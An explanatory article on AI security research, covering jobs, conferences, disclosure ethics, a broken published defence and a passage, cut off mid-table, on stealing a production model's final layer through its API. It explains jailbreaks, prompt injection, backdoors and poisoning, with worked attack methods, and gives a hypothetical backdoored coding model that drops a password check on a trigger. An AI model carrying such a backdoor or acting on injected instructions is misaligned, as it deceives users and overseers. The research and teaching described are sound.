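# Security researchers at AI labs and government centres: how they attack, defend and publish on AI models

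## The job, the employers and the terms of the field

Security researchers at AI labs and government centres study how people can attack AI models and how developers can prevent these attacks. Some work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work for public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a part of the British government that tests advanced models and publishes research. The job combines academic machine learning with security testing. Researchers run experiments and submit papers to peer review, but they also have to plan for an opponent who looks for the weakest point and keeps trying.

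Most of the models they study are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A developer then trains the model further to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An attack makes the model act against one of these aims, or extracts something that the developer or a user meant to keep private. A defence makes the attack fail, or at least makes it harder to carry out.

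### The basic terms

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, an email assistant built on a language model might read a user's inbox and send messages. One threat model for it is that the attacker wants the user's invoices, knows which assistant the user has, and can do nothing except send the user an email. An attacker who also had the user's password could get the invoices whatever the model did, so authors who don't specify whether the attacker has it haven't told readers what their defence protects against. In the blog post *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, mohannadcse, a reviewer for a large security conference, complains that many authors treat the threat model as a formality.

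Much of a threat model describes the attacker's access to the AI model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal states. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are free to copy and alter, has this access and can calculate which small change to a prompt most increases the chance of an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. A paying customer of a commercial chatbot has black-box access, which means seeing only the answers and having to work by trial and error. Some services also return probabilities with the text, which gives their customers a level of access between the two.

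Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. The same procedure can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so a company that sells fine-tuning as a service needs to defend against this use.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give an answer its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused advice on defeating a car alarm might get it by asking for a scene in a novel. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. If a shopper asks an assistant to find the cheapest kettle, one seller's web page might contain instructions, hidden from the shopper, to recommend that seller. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt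 injection, and a defence against one may do little against the other.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding model might normally write sound programs but leave out a password check when a particular company's name appears in the project. Ordinary testing will miss this unless the testers happen to use the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means placing material in the developer's training data.

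Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. If a jailbreak draws a forbidden answer to 30 out of 100 test requests, the rate is 30%. A person or program has to judge each answer, and a lenient judge raises the rate. A low rate can also mislead if the attacker can try many times. If an attack works in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Researchers therefore need to report the rate with the number of tries that the threat model allows.

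### From a question to a paper

Job advertisements and conference rules together give a fair idea of the order of work, though no employer examined here publishes a diary for the post and a full project can easily take more than a month. The most detailed advertisement is for the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* post, which closed on 30 September 2026. A red team plays the attacker, and this one attacks the safeguards that frontier labs put around dangerous capabilities.

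Research starts with a question, such as these examples from the institute: how to automate attacks on safeguards, using either a language model as the attacker or direct numerical optimisation; how to spot misuse and the development of jailbreaks when the evidence is scattered over many conversations; and what new data-poisoning attacks and defences exist. At a company, the question tends to come from a product. In its *Research Scientist, Privacy & Security* post, undated and now closed, Google DeepMind asked for research problems "inspired by the needs of protecting frontier capabilities", including model architectures that resist prompt injection by design.

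The researcher then reproduces earlier work by running the published code, or writing it where none was published, and checking that it gives the published numbers. This is dull and often slow, but comparisons depend on it, because beating a badly rebuilt version of an old defence doesn't show that a new attack beats the original.

Once a baseline works, the researcher writes down the threat model, builds the attack or defence to fit it, and measures the results. For an attack, the researcher reports the success rate, the number of queries, and some evidence that the method works on other models. For a defence, the researcher reports how often attacks still succeed when the attacker knows about the defence and designs around it (an adaptive attack), and how much the defence adds in wrongly refused requests, delay or computing cost for ordinary users. If the work has exposed a flaw in a product,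 the researcher tells the developer. The paper comes last, although at a company other people may decide whether to publish it.

Some projects end in a private report instead. UK AISI's team writes reports for the developers whose safeguards it tests, and it shares findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with British officials and with other governments. The AI Security Institute also gives a list of subjects on which the team has published:

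- automated attack algorithms, with one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking as the example
- poisoning attacks
- safety cases for safeguards, which are structured arguments that a safeguard is good enough
- the defence of fine-tuning services
- attacks by third parties on agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox
- the misuse of agents by their own users
- the filtering of data before training

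Attack and defence both figure in that list, and the same people work on both.

### What the employers ask for

UK AISI hires for two roles in this team. Research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, and UK AISI expects a strong publication record as evidence that they can do this. Research engineers build the systems that run those experiments at scale and are responsible for their reliability, speed and reproducibility. Staff may combine the roles or alternate between them. Candidates for either should have hands-on experience with language models, peer-reviewed papers at leading machine-learning conferences, and the ability to write clean research code. UK AISI lists security experience lower down, among the things that strong candidates "may also have".

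Google DeepMind asks for more experience in its June 2026 post, *Research Scientist, Evaluations, Security and Privacy*. It requires a doctorate or equivalent practical experience, four years with research agendas that span several teams or projects, three years of building benchmarks for machine-learning models and two years in security and privacy. Candidates need only one submission to a conference, a journal or a public repository. The work is mostly defensive. The researcher designs protections for Gemini, Google's family of models, and for the agents built on it, and then gets them into the product. In its undated post, Google DeepMind asked for offensive techniques as well as defensive ones.

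The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, recruited for its Offensive Security Unit in June 2026. The unit studies what attackers can do with AI, such as finding and chaining weaknesses in ordinary computer systems, far more than what they can do to an AI model. The institute asks its researchers for practical skill in penetration testing, exploit development or similar work, and welcomes deep machine-learning expertise without requiring it. Professional certificates can stand in for a degree, and a record in vulnerability disclosure or hacking competitions counts alongside publications. For a companion engineering post, the institute wants someone who can build isolated test networks in which a team can run attacks safely and repeat them.

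The employers differ more in the security clearance they require than in the skills. The Turing posts require eligibility for Developed Vetting, one of the higher levels of British security clearance, and candidates must state their past nationalities, place of birth and whether they have lived in the United Kingdom for the last ten years. UK AISI requires a criminal record check and the baseline civil service standard, strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, and may take applicants of any nationality. Google DeepMind's posts don't mention clearance.

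The AI Security Institute promises its staff access to several frontier models before release. Google DeepMind does not promise this in its job advertisements, though staff who build defences into Gemini's training presumably work with versions the public has not seen. The Turing does not advertise such access either, and its unit has less need of it.

Pay varies widely. Most UK AISI offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, with an unusual structure in which a technical allowance tops up a civil service salary. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. The Turing offers £45,505 to £51,465 on a two-year contract. Google DeepMind offers $207,000 to $301,000 in California, plus a target bonus of 20% and shares. UK AISI tries to attract people who could earn the Californian salary by offering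 influence on government and the freedom to choose research "without product pressure".

### The government side

UK AISI is part of the British government and says it has a direct line to the Prime Minister's office. It attacks models, measures the results and passes them on to companies and officials to inform their decisions. Its influence therefore depends on whether they act on the findings and, for unreleased models, on whether the companies grant it access. The institute also does more than this job, since the Misuse Red Team is one subteam of a larger Red Team, which is only one part of the institute.

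The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) began in 2024 at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference as a joint venture of the British state, universities and industry, according to its *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*. LASR's two aims are to protect national security and to help British firms sell AI security products. The Alan Turing Institute does research towards the national security aim and organises programmes with other universities; its Offensive Security Unit is part of LASR. Five University of Oxford departments and the university's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre work on AI security, supply-chain risk and national preparedness. The Centre for Secure Information Technologies at Queen's University Belfast develops AI-based security technology with companies. Plexal, a London innovation company, brings in businesses and investors.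 The government works with commercial partners to turn results into tools.

LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* sets out three research areas: the supply chain, where a firm may inherit hidden risks from a model that someone else trained; agents; and the underlying infrastructure of computing power, networks and access controls. These areas do not include testing frontier labs' safeguards, which is UK AISI's speciality. The partnership overlaps with UK AISI on poisoned models and agents, but its other work is closer to conventional cyber security and to the market.

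The US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory houses the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER). The centre's research lead and co-founder is Amir Sadovnik, a former university professor. He runs projects on AI risk, adversarial AI and the vulnerabilities of large language models, according to the laboratory's profile *Dr. Amir Sadovnik*. He also builds partnerships, organises workshops and teaches. This is the work of a research centre and includes no official role in testing companies' models before release.

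### Two kinds of conference

Researchers in this field publish at both security and machine-learning conferences. The security conferences are the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. UK AISI and Google DeepMind ask for publications in machine learning even for security jobs.

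The conferences differ most in scope. ICLR takes papers from all areas of machine learning. NeurIPS welcomes work that fits no existing category and encourages close analysis of existing methods and their limitations, which suits a paper that breaks a published defence. The security conferences are stricter. USENIX rejects machine-learning papers without review unless they matter to people who secure computer systems in general, according to its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 symposium. Jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning, backdoors and model theft all qualify, but every paper on them must contain a threat model that covers the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, how general the attack is and how practical it is.

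ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* has the same requirement. The organisers also rule out collections of examples and "trial-and-error probes", and they want evidence that an attack works across model families, so a jailbreak shown on only one chatbot would not be accepted. NDSS Symposium organisers send doubtful papers to a subcommittee, which may reject those whose main contribution lies in AI. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the broadest wording of the four, covering any paper with a clear application to security or privacy.

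USENIX invited replication papers, which verify or refute earlier results, for its 2026 symposium but accepts none for 2027. A researcher who reruns a defence and finds that it fails will now need a new attack or a wider lesson to publish the result there.

The security conferences take papers twice a year, while the machine-learning conferences take them once. The dates here for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) are those of the previous edition, taken from its notice *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*.

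| Conference | Full papers due | Notable review rules |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | 25 August 2026; 26 January 2027 | Accept, accept once a committee member approves small changes, or reject; no major revisions |
| IEEE S&P | 5 June and 13 November 2025 (2026 edition) | Accept or reject; rejected papers wait a year from submission |
| CCS 2026 | 14 January and 29 April 2026 | Accept, minor revision or reject |
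| NDSS 2027 | 6 May and 19 August 2026 | Accept, minor revision, major revision or reject |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | One round; decisions on 24 September 2026 |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | One round; authors' names become public whatever the decision |

NDSS and NeurIPS had the same submission deadline in May 2026, and NDSS forbids simultaneous submission, so authors with a paper that suited both had to choose between the two audiences. The choice of conference also affects what readers see. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy publishes each accepted paper with a short review giving the committee's reasons for acceptance and any remaining concerns, and the authors may reply in print. ICLR removes anonymity from every paper after review, including rejected ones.

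Company researchers both submit papers to these committees and serve on them. Nicolas Papernot, who has posts at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and Google DeepMind, chairs the programme of IEEE S&P 2027 with Michelle Mazurek of the University of Maryland. The symposium excludes chairs from decisions on papers in which they have a conflict of interest, and requires authors and reviewers to declare financial and non-financial competing interests.

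### Ethics rules and coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developer about a flaw, and allowing time to fix it, before publishing. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), the call for its 2026 symposium, gives the fullest explanation of the reasons. CCS has adopted its ethics guidelines, and the 2027 USENIX call still recommends them. Publishing before a fix reveals the flaw to attackers. Staying silent is also dangerous, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently while the developer is unaware of it. USENIX therefore expects researchers to tell the developer as soon as they discover a vulnerability, unless they can show that a delay serves the people at risk. Their paper should state whom they told and what happened as a result. If a flaw affects many organisations, researchers can go through a coordinating body such as CISA,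 the American cyber security agency.

The custom of telling a vendor about a flaw before publishing it grew up around software, where the vendor can usually write a patch. A weakness that comes from a model's training may have no quick fix, and other companies' models may share it. Researchers therefore have to judge how long to wait and whom to tell, and defend those decisions to reviewers.

Security conferences differ in how strictly they enforce the custom of disclosing flaws. At USENIX in 2026, a paper could be rejected if its authors had not disclosed before submission and gave no convincing reason for the delay. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy strongly recommends disclosure by submission and, with rare exceptions, requires it by the rebuttal deadline, when authors' replies to reviewers are due. NDSS Symposium organisers ask authors to report flaws with a potentially high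 impact, or at least discuss a plan to do so. Both IEEE S&P and NDSS have ethics committees that examine papers that reviewers flag.

Rules on written ethics statements are looser than they were. USENIX made an ethics appendix compulsory for 2026 but only "strongly encouraged" for 2027, reasoning that established methods need little discussion and that the effort should go into new or substantial risks. Its reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper and can recommend rejection. CCS asks for an appendix only when a paper raises concerns, and NDSS makes the section optional. The machine-learning side uses a general code, the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which covers harm done during research and the wider effects of the results, and informs a checklist for submissions.

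Two of the USENIX guidelines are particularly relevant to researchers who attack a commercial model from outside. Experiments on a live service can cost the provider money or disrupt other customers, so USENIX asks researchers to look for other methods first and to keep the experiment small. If a test would break the provider's terms of service, researchers must at least have weighed the risks and concluded that the breach is appropriate. They can't justify the breach by citing earlier researchers who did the same. USENIX also says that the ethical choice is sometimes not to publish, or not to do the research.

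The security conferences also press authors to release their code and data, which can conflict with caution about attacks. USENIX and CCS both require an appendix on the subject and accept the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold material from the public, though reviewers may still need to see it. That makes the submission system a target. In January 2026, ACM CCS (2026) announced that a breach of HotCRP, the software it uses to collect papers, had let outsiders download about 500 files. The flaw has since been fixed. If any of those files was a paper describing an unrepaired weakness in a product, the developer would have had a head start on fixing it only if the paper's authors had already been in touch.

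## Reproducing a published defence that failed

IEEE S&P accepted Sabre, a defence for machine-learning classifiers, for its May 2024 meeting. Two weeks before the meeting, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, published a rebuttal, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024). He changed one line of Sabre's released code, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The original paper had reported good results because a mistake in its test severely weakened the attack.

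### Adversarial examples and Sabre's claims

An adversarial example is an input that makes a model do something wrong. The usual example is a stop sign with small changes that a driver would ignore but that make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign. Researchers have also constructed passages of text that made ChatGPT write hateful text it would previously have refused to write. Much of the research on defences still uses small image classifiers, where the attacker's power is easy to state as a number.

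That number is usually a limit on how far the attacker can change any one pixel. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, an attacker with a limit of ε must keep |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, researchers typically set ε at 0.3. The attacker can brighten a black pixel to 0.3 or darken a white one to 0.7, and a person can still read the digit. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly no matter what changes the attacker makes within the limit.

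In *Sabre*, Diallo and Patras (2024) tried to raise robust accuracy by cleaning each input before the model classifies it. Sabre filters the input by frequency, roughly as an audio engineer removes hiss from a recording, then reconstructs a clean version with a neural network. They assume the attacker has white-box access, so a fair test must let the attacker use everything about the model.

### Two impossible results

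Some of Sabre's published results were impossible, and a reader could have seen this without running any code. Carlini (2024) identified two of them in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*.

On MNIST, Diallo and Patras reported a robust accuracy of more than 60% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. But pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so none is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, and the attacker can replace every image with the same plain grey square. Whatever label the model gives that square will be correct for only about one image in ten. This holds for any model, however it was trained, so a robust accuracy far above 10% means that the test missed an attack.

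The other result was an accuracy of 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the strongest attack can never make a model more accurate than it is without one. Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which improves accuracy. Carlini answered that, if so, submitting the original images would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

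The symposium had made a similar mistake the year before, in 2023, when it accepted a paper on another defence. The paper reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. With a limit of 1, an attacker can already swap any image for any other. The paper also claimed that its classifier withstood attackers who could overwrite the central 90% of the image, which contains almost the whole digit. Carlini concluded that the reviewers either could not do the work correctly or were too busy to do so. He also admitted that he felt bad about criticising volunteers.

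### Gradient masking and the faulty line

Impossible results like these are a sign of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient that an attack uses but leaves the model's weakness in place. The gradient measures how much the model's error would grow or shrink if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. An attacker with white-box access can calculate it, change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat until the model gives a wrong answer. This attack fails if the gradient is zero or misleading, but the images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who finds them another way will succeed.

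Rounding is a simple way to produce this effect. If a defence rounds each pixel to one decimal place, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero. Attackers' standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They use the real rounding step to compute the model's answer, but a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. This works only if the substitute behaves roughly like the step it replaces. If the step already has a good gradient, a substitute can only make the attack worse.

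Diallo and Patras had made this mistake in their evaluation. They applied BPDA to Sabre's cleaning step, which didn't need it, so their attack used a poor approximation of the gradient when the correct one was available. Carlini reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that robust accuracy fell to 0% when he removed BPDA and left the rest of the attack unchanged.

### The exchange with the authors

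Carlini told the authors about the bug before he published. They replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and they released a new version. He accepted that researchers can introduce bugs when they tidy code for release. But the new version included a step that rounds the pixel values, which the paper had never described. Attacking this step did require BPDA, which the authors had left out. Carlini changed one more line and broke the defence again.

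Diallo and Patras defended omitting the rounding step by saying that it was not fundamental to their method and that conference papers have limited space. Carlini objected that their position was inconsistent. He argued that the paper should have described the step if Sabre is secure only with it, and that the defence in the paper should have survived his first attack if the step is unnecessary.

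The authors then said the new version was also incomplete and needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks to ask for the code or a description. He then appealed to the symposium's programme chairs, which did not help either, and he published his paper on 6 May 2024. Late that month the authors sent him a third version, with a patch of roughly 300 lines that again included changes not described in their paper. He broke it by disabling one line. He revised his own paper on 27 May and again on 1 July.

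This account of the exchange is Carlini's, and the authors might describe it differently. The technical claim depends much less on his word, because he used the authors' code and each of his changes is small enough for a sceptic to repeat.

Sabre was research code, not a product, so the purpose of telling its authors first was to let them correct the record or point out an error in the attack. Carlini published the results in a blog post and a preprint. He withheld little, and the post shows the lines he changed in the first two versions. By then he had broken more than 30 published defences, and he ended the post by offering dinner to anyone who breaks the next one published at a top security conference before he does.

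### How to reproduce a defence

The case suggests an order of work for anyone who wants to test a published defence:

1. Run the authors' code without changes, on the same data and with the same settings. This also shows whether they have released everything that the paper describes.
2. Match the reported number. If the original attack leaves the model 90% accurate in the paper and 50% accurate on the new machine, the difference may come from a software version or a missing file.
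3. Check that a stronger attacker never does worse. Robust accuracy should not rise when the attacker may change the image more, or when the attacker gains white-box access, since an attacker can ignore extra freedom and extra information. It should never exceed the accuracy without an attack, and when the attacker can change everything it should fall to chance or below.
4. Adapt the attack to the defence. The researcher goes through the defence step by step, finds where a useful gradient disappears, and works around that step alone.

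The third check takes little more than a graph of accuracy against the size of the allowed change, and that graph would have been enough to cast doubt on Sabre. The fourth takes judgement, because BPDA was wrong for one part of Sabre and necessary for another. A single working attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack may only mean that the researcher chose a bad one. Researchers have since used the same approach on defences for language models and on open-weight models meant to resist harmful fine-tuning.

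### Artifact badges

Conferences have their own way of checking code. In artifact evaluation, a committee checks that a paper's code and data exist, run and give the reported results. IEEE S&P's *Badges* sets out three awards:

- Artifact Available means that the material is public and in permanent storage.
- Artifact Functional means that it is documented and complete, and that it runs on machines other than the authors'.
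- Artifact Reproduced means that the committee repeated the experiments and got results that support the paper's main claims, within an allowed tolerance.

Sabre probably did not go through artifact evaluation. In slides on the history of artifact evaluation committees, Olszewski (2024) dated them to 2020 at USENIX Security, 2023 at CCS and 2025 at NDSS, and put a question mark beside IEEE S&P. That conference had a committee by 2026. Authors can choose to submit their artifacts after acceptance, and at least two committee members examine each submission.

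USENIX is stricter about availability. For its 2026 symposium, it accepted papers only on condition that the committee could find the promised artifacts in permanent storage, or that reviewers had approved a reason for withholding them. A GitHub page doesn't count, because its owner can change or delete it. The badges for functionality and reproduced results are optional. The 2026 NDSS committee evaluated 114 artifacts, of which 112 earned the badge for availability, 97 for functionality and 70 for reproduced results, according to secartifacts' *Results*.

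The rules on secret material matter most to researchers at companies. USENIX lets authors apply for the functional and reproduced badges even if they will never release their files publicly. IEEE S&P will wait for an exploit under embargo, but it refuses to evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never be released. A lab that tested an attack on an unreleased model could therefore have USENIX's committee confirm the result in confidence, if it was willing to show the committee the material.

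None of the badges would necessarily have exposed the fault in Sabre. A committee that repeats an experiment with a broken attack gets the same inflated result as the authors, which supports their claim. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, a 2023 study by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, also warns in a footnote that errors in the code carry through a reproduction.

### How often reproduction works

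Many attempts at reproduction fail before they produce any result. Olszewski and his colleagues, all at the University of Florida, collected 744 papers published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They included every paper whose authors trained and measured a machine-learning model, so many of the papers concern malware, passwords or network traffic rather than attacks on AI. The team allowed up to one hour to set up and debug each artifact and up to ten hours for training. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

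Authors had released code for 298 of the papers, or 40%. Of these releases, 56% did not run. Another 18% ran but lacked arguments or outputs that the team needed, 4% gave different results from the paper, and 20% gave the same results. Across the four conferences, the team reproduced the results of 59 papers, about 8% of all 744. A more patient team would surely have got some of the others to work, and a paper can be correct even if its code no longer runs.

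The most common obstacle was software that had changed since publication. Authors often failed to record which version of a package they had used, and the current version did not work. Files, data and instructions were also missing. One artifact had more than 70 files and no directions, and its main file was commented out, so it did nothing. Another printed only the word "DONE!" when it was supposed to demonstrate a performance gain.

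The University of Florida team later studied four other security conferences, this time including papers outside machine learning. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, found artifacts for 579 of 2,009 papers. Only 10% of the papers had an artifact that ran, and 3.9% had one that reproduced the results.

Artifacts with badges should work more often, since a committee has already made them work. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested this at the University of Southern California with 97 artifacts from two security conferences, PETS and ACSAC, all of which had the badge for reproduced results. Twelve had disappeared or lacked an essential part. Of the other 85, 23 needed hardware or software that other researchers may not easily get, 19 did not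 run within an hour, and 43 ran.

Ballon writes in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an article from the researchers' institute, that only 23 of the 97 artifacts were easy to reuse, meaning that they took less than ten minutes of active work. Three stopped working within four months of their evaluation. The sample covers security research in general, not just AI. Mirkovic and her colleagues did not test whether the papers' claims were true, so their figures describe only how well the code has lasted.

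| Study | Sample | Artifacts that ran | Artifacts that gave the published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2023 | 744 machine-learning papers, 298 with code | 44% of the 298 | 20% of the 298 |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2025 | 2,009 security papers, 579 with artifacts | 35% of artifacts | 3.9% of all papers |
| Mirkovic and colleagues, 2026 | 97 artifacts with the badge for reproduced results | 43 of the 97 | Not tested |

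Evidence that artifact evaluation committees help is mixed. In the 2023 study, the share of papers with code did not rise significantly after USENIX introduced its committee in 2020 (p = 0.068), though artifacts that went through the committee worked more often than others. The 2025 study found a similar advantage at ACSAC, where the committee evaluated over 90% of artifacts. WiSec, a smaller conference on wireless and mobile security, also had a committee, but its artifacts did about as well as those at two conferences without one. These comparisons can't rule out that committees mostly attract authors who would have released good code anyway.

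### AI agents as reproducers and attackers

Much of this work is programming, so researchers have started to hand it to AI agents. Mirkovic and her colleagues used web-based AI tools to help repair artifacts that would not run. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could break defences against adversarial examples on its own. They chose this task because security experts do it regularly, so a model that succeeds would be immediately useful to those experts.

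Some of the defences in the benchmark resemble homework exercises or hacking-competition puzzles, and the rest come from real research code. The team's agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, it broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%), which is a good reason not to judge such agents by exercises. Carlini and his colleagues published these figures in March 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

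*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether an agent can break a particular defence, but agents can also search for better attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research discovered attack algorithms for language models that outperform the previous best. Agents are well suited to this search because they can try a variation, measure the attack success rate and keep the changes that raise it.

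However, the search depends on accurate measurement. An agent that tried to improve Sabre using its original test would have scored well with a defence that did not work. The checks that revealed Sabre's failure are also simple enough to automate, and an agent could run the grey-square attack before trusting any other result.

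## Recovering a hidden layer of a production model through its API

Frontier labs don't publish the code or weights of their commercial models. Customers use the models through an API, an interface that lets software send a prompt and get an answer back. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that an ordinary customer could still calculate part of such a model. They recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and the others at ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and McGill University.

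Their threat model is a strict form of black-box access, which rules out even timing measurements and leaks between users of one server.

Researchers had stolen models before, but only small ones. On his website, Carlini describes a 2020 method that copies a neural network layer by layer, starting from the input. The copied parameters match the original to 30 bits of precision. That method requires the attacker to feed in arbitrary numbers and make tiny changes to them. A language model accepts only text, so the 2024 attack starts from the output instead.

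### The low-rank argument

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 100,000 for GPT-4. For each prompt, most of the network's work goes into calculating a list of d numbers called the hidden state, h. The final layer is a matrix W with V rows and d columns. It turns the hidden state into V logits, the raw scores that the model gives to every possible next token before they become probabilities:

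z = Wh

The number d is the model's width, and it is much smaller than V. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

The attack relies on this difference. A list of logits has V entries, but it is always a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the entries of h as the weights. Every list the model can produce therefore lies in a d-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space. Similarly, each point on a flat sheet of paper in a room has three coordinates, but the sheet fills only two dimensions.

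To find d, the attacker sends n random prompts, where n is larger than d, and stacks the resulting lists of logits as the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of the corresponding hidden states, then Q = WH. The rank of Q, which is the maximum number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed d. It equals d when W and H both have rank d, which they almost always do in practice.

The attacker finds the rank of Q with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that factors Q as UΣRᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the entries of Σ, the singular values, measure how far the data extend along each of them. With perfect arithmetic, exactly d singular values would be above zero. Computers round their numbers, so the rest come out tiny instead of zero, and the attacker finds d by looking for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next.

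Carlini and colleagues first tested the attack on six open-weight models whose widths are public. The result was exact or off by one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, they got 757 instead of the published 768. They then examined the model's hidden states directly and found that, at its normal numerical precision, it uses only 757 directions, as the attack had measured.

### A toy example, and why W stays ambiguous

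Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state h | Logits z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| 3 | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The attacker sees only the last column. The logits for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1, so they add no new direction. The matrix of all three lists of logits has singular values 8.95, 3.99 and 0. Two are above zero, so the hidden layer has a width of two.

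To recover W, the attacker uses the logits for prompts 1 and 2 as the columns of a matrix A, which has the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). A equals WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden states, so the attacker has recovered W multiplied by an invertible matrix they don't know. A real attack uses the product of U and Σ instead of A. This product has the same ambiguity but uses all the answers, so rounding errors matter less.

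More prompts will not reveal G. Imagine a second model whose final layer is A and whose hidden states for the three prompts are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). It produces exactly the logits in the table. In general,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

for any invertible G, so a model with the final layer WG and the hidden states G⁻¹h gives the same answers as the original to every prompt. An attacker who sees only answers can't tell which of the two is behind the API.

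This argument assumes that the earlier layers could produce G⁻¹h instead of h. Carlini's team proved that in the usual kinds of language model this is always possible for some G, so nobody can recover W exactly from the logits. Most of these models also rescale their hidden states to a standard length, and for them the proof covers only rotations and reflections. An attacker could in principle use this restriction to remove about half of the d² unknown numbers in G. The team did so for a model with 14 million parameters, but the calculation grows too fast with d to be practical for a large one.

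For LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million entries and G about 17 million, so an attacker would get most of the information in the layer. When the true W is available, researchers can check the copy by finding the best-fitting G and measuring the remaining error. On the six open-weight models, the typical error per entry was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

### Log-probabilities instead of logits

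No commercial API that the team knew of returned logits. Several returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. The log-probability of token i is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_V)

The second term is the same for every token in a given answer. For prompt 1 in the toy example it is 3.44, so the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) become (−2.44, −1.44, −0.44, −3.44). For prompt 2 it is 5.42. Subtracting the same number from every entry in an answer can add at most one dimension to the subspace, even though that number differs between answers.

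Subtracting the average of each list from its entries removes the shift. Prompt 1 then gives (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5) whether the attacker starts from logits or from log-probabilities. The low-rank argument still works because subtracting the average is linear and can't raise the rank. The subtraction also removes the absolute level of the logits, which has no effect on the probabilities.

A bigger obstacle was that APIs returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. But some also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a chatbot from using a certain word. A customer could combine the two features over many requests to work out the scores of all the other tokens. Finding the width takes fewer requests than recovering the full layer, because the attacker needs the scores of only somewhat more than d tokens in each answer.

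### Five OpenAI models

The API for Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but only OpenAI gave permission in advance to attack its production models. The team attacked five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
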